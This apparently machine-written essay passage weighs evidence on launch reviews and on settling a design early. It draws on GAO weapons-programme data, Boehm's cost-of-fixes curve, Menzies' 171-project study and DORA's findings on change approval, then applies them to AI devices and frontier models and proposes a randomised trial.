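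Paperwork did little good when it contained only assertions. Challenger's certificates recorded managers' judgment that the boosters were ready, but the engineers' photographs of soot stayed lower down the organisation. Similarly, key engineers at the FAA did not hear about the 737 MAX's revised software. If every waiver and unresolved objection had to reach the person who signs, together with the evidence behind it, a middle manager could no longer settle the matter without that person's knowledge.

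Publication came too late to affect any of the four decisions, but it can improve later ones. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra with the promises it published after GPT-4o.

Four decisions are too few to establish any of this firmly. If six conditions have nothing to do with the outcome, and each is as likely to be present as absent, the chance that at least one matches the outcome in all four decisions is 1 − (15/16)⁶, or about 32 per cent. The choice of decisions also matters, since Starliner would have counted as a failure if the comparison had used its launch instead of its return.

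These decisions are also famous, and investigators rarely study a launch that went ahead over objections and turned out fine. Boisjoly testified that managers at other companies had sometimes overruled their engineers, and he accepted their right to do so. If this is common and usually harmless, an overruled engineer is a weaker warning sign than Challenger suggests. The claim that the burden of proof was reversed has better support than the others, because participants in two separate reviews described it to investigators.

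Companies and agencies could provide much better evidence by publishing the outcome of every launch review, with the number of serious objections and what happened to each. If a gate would normally refuse one launch in ten, it would approve 30 in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. Such a run could mean that the products were excellent or that the reviewers would not refuse any launch, and the record of objections would help to show which. If staff had raised serious concerns at ten of the 30 reviews and none had delayed a launch, the quality of the products would probably not explain the approvals.

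## Whether settling the design early saves effort and prevents failures

Supporters of settling the design early expect it to let engineers find mistakes while they are still easy to correct. The product should then reach reviewers with few serious faults, so they face less pressure to approve a bad launch. The best evidence comes from weapons programmes and ordinary software, and it is mixed.

### Cost and delay in weapons programmes

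The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has assessed the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes annually for more than 20 years. Before development starts, it wants each programme to show that its technology works. By the critical design review, the programme should show that its design is stable, and before production starts, it should show that a factory can build the product. GAO's main test of a stable design is whether the programme has released at least 90 per cent of its engineering drawings.

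GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compared programmes that followed these practices with programmes that did not:

| Practice | Growth in unit cost, with and without it | Growth in schedule, with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the preliminary design review before system development | −13.1% and 33.6% | 11.6% and 46.3% |
| Release 90% of drawings by the critical design review | −5.5% and 45.1% | 10.3% and 50.3% |
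| Test a prototype of the whole system by the critical design review | No significant difference listed | 13.3% and 43.2% |

On these averages, a missile estimated at $1 million would cost about $945,000 if the programme finished its drawings on time, and $1.45 million if it did not.

The differences are large, but the samples are small. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) described the previous year's version of this analysis, which covered 17 programmes, as "exploratory". In a group of eight programmes, a single one whose costs tripled would raise average cost growth by 25 percentage points. The estimates have also changed. In 2020, an early preliminary design review was associated with 46.7 points less cost growth and 34.7 points less schedule growth, but Defense One (2022) gave GAO's figures as 36 and 31 per cent.

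*Defense Acquisition Best Practices* (Heard, 2022), a master's thesis by a US Navy officer, tested GAO's claim on 34 programmes at similar stages. Of the 31 with data on drawings, ten had met the 90 per cent standard. Their schedules had grown significantly less than those of the other 21 (p = 0.027), but their unit, development and procurement costs did not differ significantly. Heard tested two practices against five outcomes, and this was the only significant result of the ten. If neither practice had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 24 per cent chance of at least one result this strong. The abstract's claim of a "clear link" with performance is therefore too strong.

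Difficulty could also explain much of GAO's result, because an easy design is quicker to draw and less likely to run over budget. Suppose that finishing the drawings early has no effect on costs, that easy programmes overrun their budgets by 5 per cent and hard ones by 55 per cent, and that there are equal numbers of each. If 80 per cent of the easy programmes and 20 per cent of the hard ones finish their drawings on time, those that finish on time will average 15 per cent cost growth and the rest 45 per cent. Good management could also explain the result, since a capable team will tend to finish its drawings on time and control its costs. GAO did look at one other possible explanation, the type of contract, and found no clear relationship with cost or schedule in 21 programmes.

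Cost growth also depends on how good the first estimate was. Suppose two identical programmes each end up costing $1.3 billion. The official estimate for the first is made before the preliminary design review and is $1 billion, so its growth is 30 per cent. The estimate for the second is made after the review and is $1.25 billion, so its growth is 4 per cent. Congress can plan better with the second estimate, but the second programme saved no money. This problem affects the result for the preliminary design review more than the result for drawings, because engineers release drawings after the official estimate.

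GAO consistently advises finding out whether a design works before paying to build it. This leaves room to change the goals, and GAO has never argued for settling everything at the start. The successful companies in its 2002 study, *Best Practices*, kept each new design manageable by improving their products in steps, and proved that each design was stable before committing to it. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), GAO praised companies whose cost and schedule goals change with their customers' needs. But a month later, its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes on a rapid route had started with immature technology, which was delaying delivery.

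### The rising cost of late fixes

Software engineers usually defend early design with a curve that Barry Boehm published in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which combined data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs, TRW and GTE. The cost of fixing a mistake rose about a hundredfold between the requirements stage and delivery in large projects, but much less in small ones. Winston Royce had given a similar warning in 1970, based on his own experience.

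*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced later claims about the cost of late fixes and found that nearly all led back to Boehm. A 2004 NASA paper, for instance, listed nine sources for this cost. Only Boehm's used data from real projects, and four were fictitious examples. The original data points are no longer available.

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time to the minute, and recorded when each mistake entered the project and when somebody removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of mistakes it removed, so their figures include finding a mistake, fixing it and checking the fix. These are the median times in minutes:

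| Origin of the mistake | Removed in the first review | In unit testing | In integration testing | In system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of these increases was statistically significant. The study's only significant increase was for mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to remove in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, a threefold increase that is far below Boehm's hundredfold one.

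However, the slowest tenth of requirements mistakes took at least 42 minutes each to remove in the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing, a difference the averages do not show. The projects were also small, with a median of six people working for 61 days, and the data stop before delivery, after which a fix may mean recalling a product. The projects included 19 in aviation and 15 in medical devices, but Menzies and colleagues found these subgroups too small and too variable to analyse separately.

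The evidence is also limited because every team used the Team Software Process, in which developers check their own work against a list and colleagues inspect it before testing. The teams removed 44 per cent of the recorded mistakes before coding began. Menzies and colleagues argue that this process mainly improves record-keeping and could not by itself eliminate such a large effect. They may be right, but the projects show only that the remaining mistakes take little effort to fix late when a team has already looked hard for mistakes early, not what happens when a team skips the early work.

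Other evidence that Menzies and colleagues collected suggests why the results differ so much. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM reported that on large projects, a fix after delivery cost 137 and 117 times as much as an early one, respectively. In a million-line missile defence system, the cost of fixes rose only slowly during coding and testing. Boehm attributed this to the team removing the main architectural risks early. A late fix is expensive when many other parts depend on the mistake, or when engineers have to repeat a lot of testing.

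How much longer late repairs take matters when a team decides how much early checking to do. Suppose a ten-hour design review finds two mistakes, each of which takes 15 minutes to repair. If late repairs take 1.5 times as long, the review saves 15 minutes of repair work and isn't worth holding for that reason alone. If they take 100 times as long, it saves almost 50 hours of repair work.

These studies measure effort, but a project can finish on time and at low cost and still produce a dangerous system. There is less evidence on whether settling the design early prevents failures. Menzies and colleagues cite a long-term field study by Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, which found that more disciplined development was associated with fewer severe faults in large or complex systems. But disciplined development includes much more than an early design, so the finding gives only indirect support.

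### Outside approval of software changes

A design freeze also requires someone to approve each later change. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group now at Google Cloud, has studied approval in companies that run websites and other online services. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in software. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that this requirement was associated with fewer failed changes.

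The first result is partly circular. DORA grouped respondents by four measures, two of which were how often they released software and how long a change took to reach users. An approval board worsens both measures, so it pushes an organisation towards the lowest group even if its software is excellent.

The result on failures is more informative, because the board exists to prevent them. But the survey covered each organisation at only one point in time, and DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after something has gone wrong. Suppose 30 per cent of a company's changes fail. It sets up a board, and the rate falls to 15 per cent, the same as at a competitor that never needed one. A survey taken afterwards would find no difference between the two, even though the board had halved the first company's rate.

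DORA also had respondents estimate their own failure rates, and recruited them by asking people to pass the survey on. According to RedMonk, an analyst firm, the failure rate did not fit well with DORA's other measures, and DORA revised the set in 2024.

DORA offers a plausible reason why approval could backfire. If each release has to wait for a board, teams save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to fail and harder to diagnose. Its survey data supported this. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change while automated tests check for faults. This still prevents authors from approving their own changes, and it resembles the independence that DO-178C requires of people who verify aircraft software.

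The consequences of failure are very different, though, because an airline cannot undo a crash. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and needs a repair, and the best teams it studies typically restore service in less than an hour. A web company can therefore learn from a bad change with little harm.

### Writing the record in a better order than the work

In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements accepted that no real project follows the ideal order, for several reasons. Customers seldom know exactly what they want. Designers discover important details only when they start building, and some of those details force them to go back. People make mistakes, and outside events change the requirements. Designers also start with favourite ideas, or have to reuse software from another project.

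Parnas and Clements still recommended following the ideal process as closely as possible and then writing the documents it would have produced. When a team changes its mind, it corrects the requirements and design documents so that they describe the current system in a logical order. A new engineer can then learn how the system works without reading about abandoned ideas. They compared this to mathematics, where a published proof is usually much tidier than the work that led to it. They also wanted designers to record which alternatives they had rejected and why, so that nobody would waste time on them again.

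Their argument draws on experience and does not compare projects. It is persuasive for design documents, but applying it to test limits would be dangerous. If the infusion pump's makers revised their records to show a 75-second limit from the start, they would hide that they had chosen it after seeing a 74-second alarm. A team can rewrite its explanation of the design as often as it likes, as long as it keeps the original date and value of every test limit.

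### Models built into devices

The case for settling the design early is strongest when a trained model goes into a physical product. Suppose the team building the runway camera learns after final verification that its training pictures include no wet runways. It has to collect new pictures and repeat most of the W-shaped process. If collecting the pictures takes three weeks at any stage and the repeated work takes another 12, fixing the problem late takes 15 weeks instead of three. It would take much longer if the camera itself could not handle glare from a wet surface, because the manufacturer would then have to change the hardware.

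GAO's findings are more relevant here than DORA's, since weapons programmes also involve hardware that is expensive to rebuild and retest. A network has no engineering drawings to count, but the closest equivalents are the choice of sensors, the operational design domain and the data requirements, which a team can settle before the main training run. The team can still check whether those choices are realistic by experimenting with small networks first, much as Royce recommended building a pilot version.

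### Frontier models

Developers retrain frontier models every few months and discover many of their abilities only afterwards, so a detailed early specification would soon be out of date. Late changes are also much harder to make in some parts of the system than in others. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions in one night. Repeating post-training takes longer, repeating pretraining can take months, and publishing the weights cannot be undone.

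It therefore makes sense to settle early the decisions that are hard to reverse and leave the others open. Menzies and colleagues describe a similar division in US defence projects, where engineers fix the basic design of an aircraft carrier early but can develop its radar displays in short cycles. For a frontier model, the early decisions would include the pretraining data, containment and the security of the weights. Developers should also set the pass marks for safety tests early. They can decide the model's tone and the exact wording of its refusals later.

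DORA's findings apply best to small updates of a model that the developer hosts and can roll back. A newly pretrained model is one very large change, the kind DORA warns about. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, a guide for companies, advises extra scrutiny for high-risk changes and keeps a role for boards in decisions that trade speed against business risk. The survey is therefore a poor argument against outside review of a frontier model's release.

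AI tools make code much easier to rewrite, which should flatten Boehm's curve, but somebody still has to check the result. Google Cloud (2025) reported that greater use of AI was associated with less stable software delivery. CircleCI, which sells automated testing, found in *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) that AI-driven changes were breaking more often and taking longer to fix. If checking becomes most of the work of changing a product, settling the design early will save the most effort in products that need a lot of retesting.

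### A trial for AI projects

A randomised trial could separate the effect of settling the design early from the effects of project difficulty and team skill. Several companies would randomly assign comparable AI projects to two groups. Teams in the first group would settle their requirements, data specification and model design before the main training run, and would need formal approval for later changes. Teams in the second group could revise all three freely until the final test. Outside evaluators would set the same pass marks for both groups in advance and keep the test data hidden.

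The researchers would compare the total hours of work, the hours spent redoing earlier work (rework), and the number of serious failures in the hidden tests and the first six months of use. Rework varies widely between projects. If the natural logarithm of rework hours had a standard deviation of 1, the trial would need about 35 projects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of rework.

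No company trains 70 frontier models, so frontier developers would have to run the trial on post-training updates, which are more frequent. Device makers could use small prototypes. They could also measure Boehm's curve by planting the same mistake in every prototype's requirements, such as a missing weather condition, and telling half the teams about it before training and half after verification. The ratio of the two groups' repair costs would show how much more expensive a mistake is to fix when it is found late, without relying on 50-year-old data.

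The trial would need enough projects of each kind to report results for devices and frontier models separately. Settling the design early could save a lot of effort on runway cameras but waste time on chatbots, and a combined average might not show the difference.
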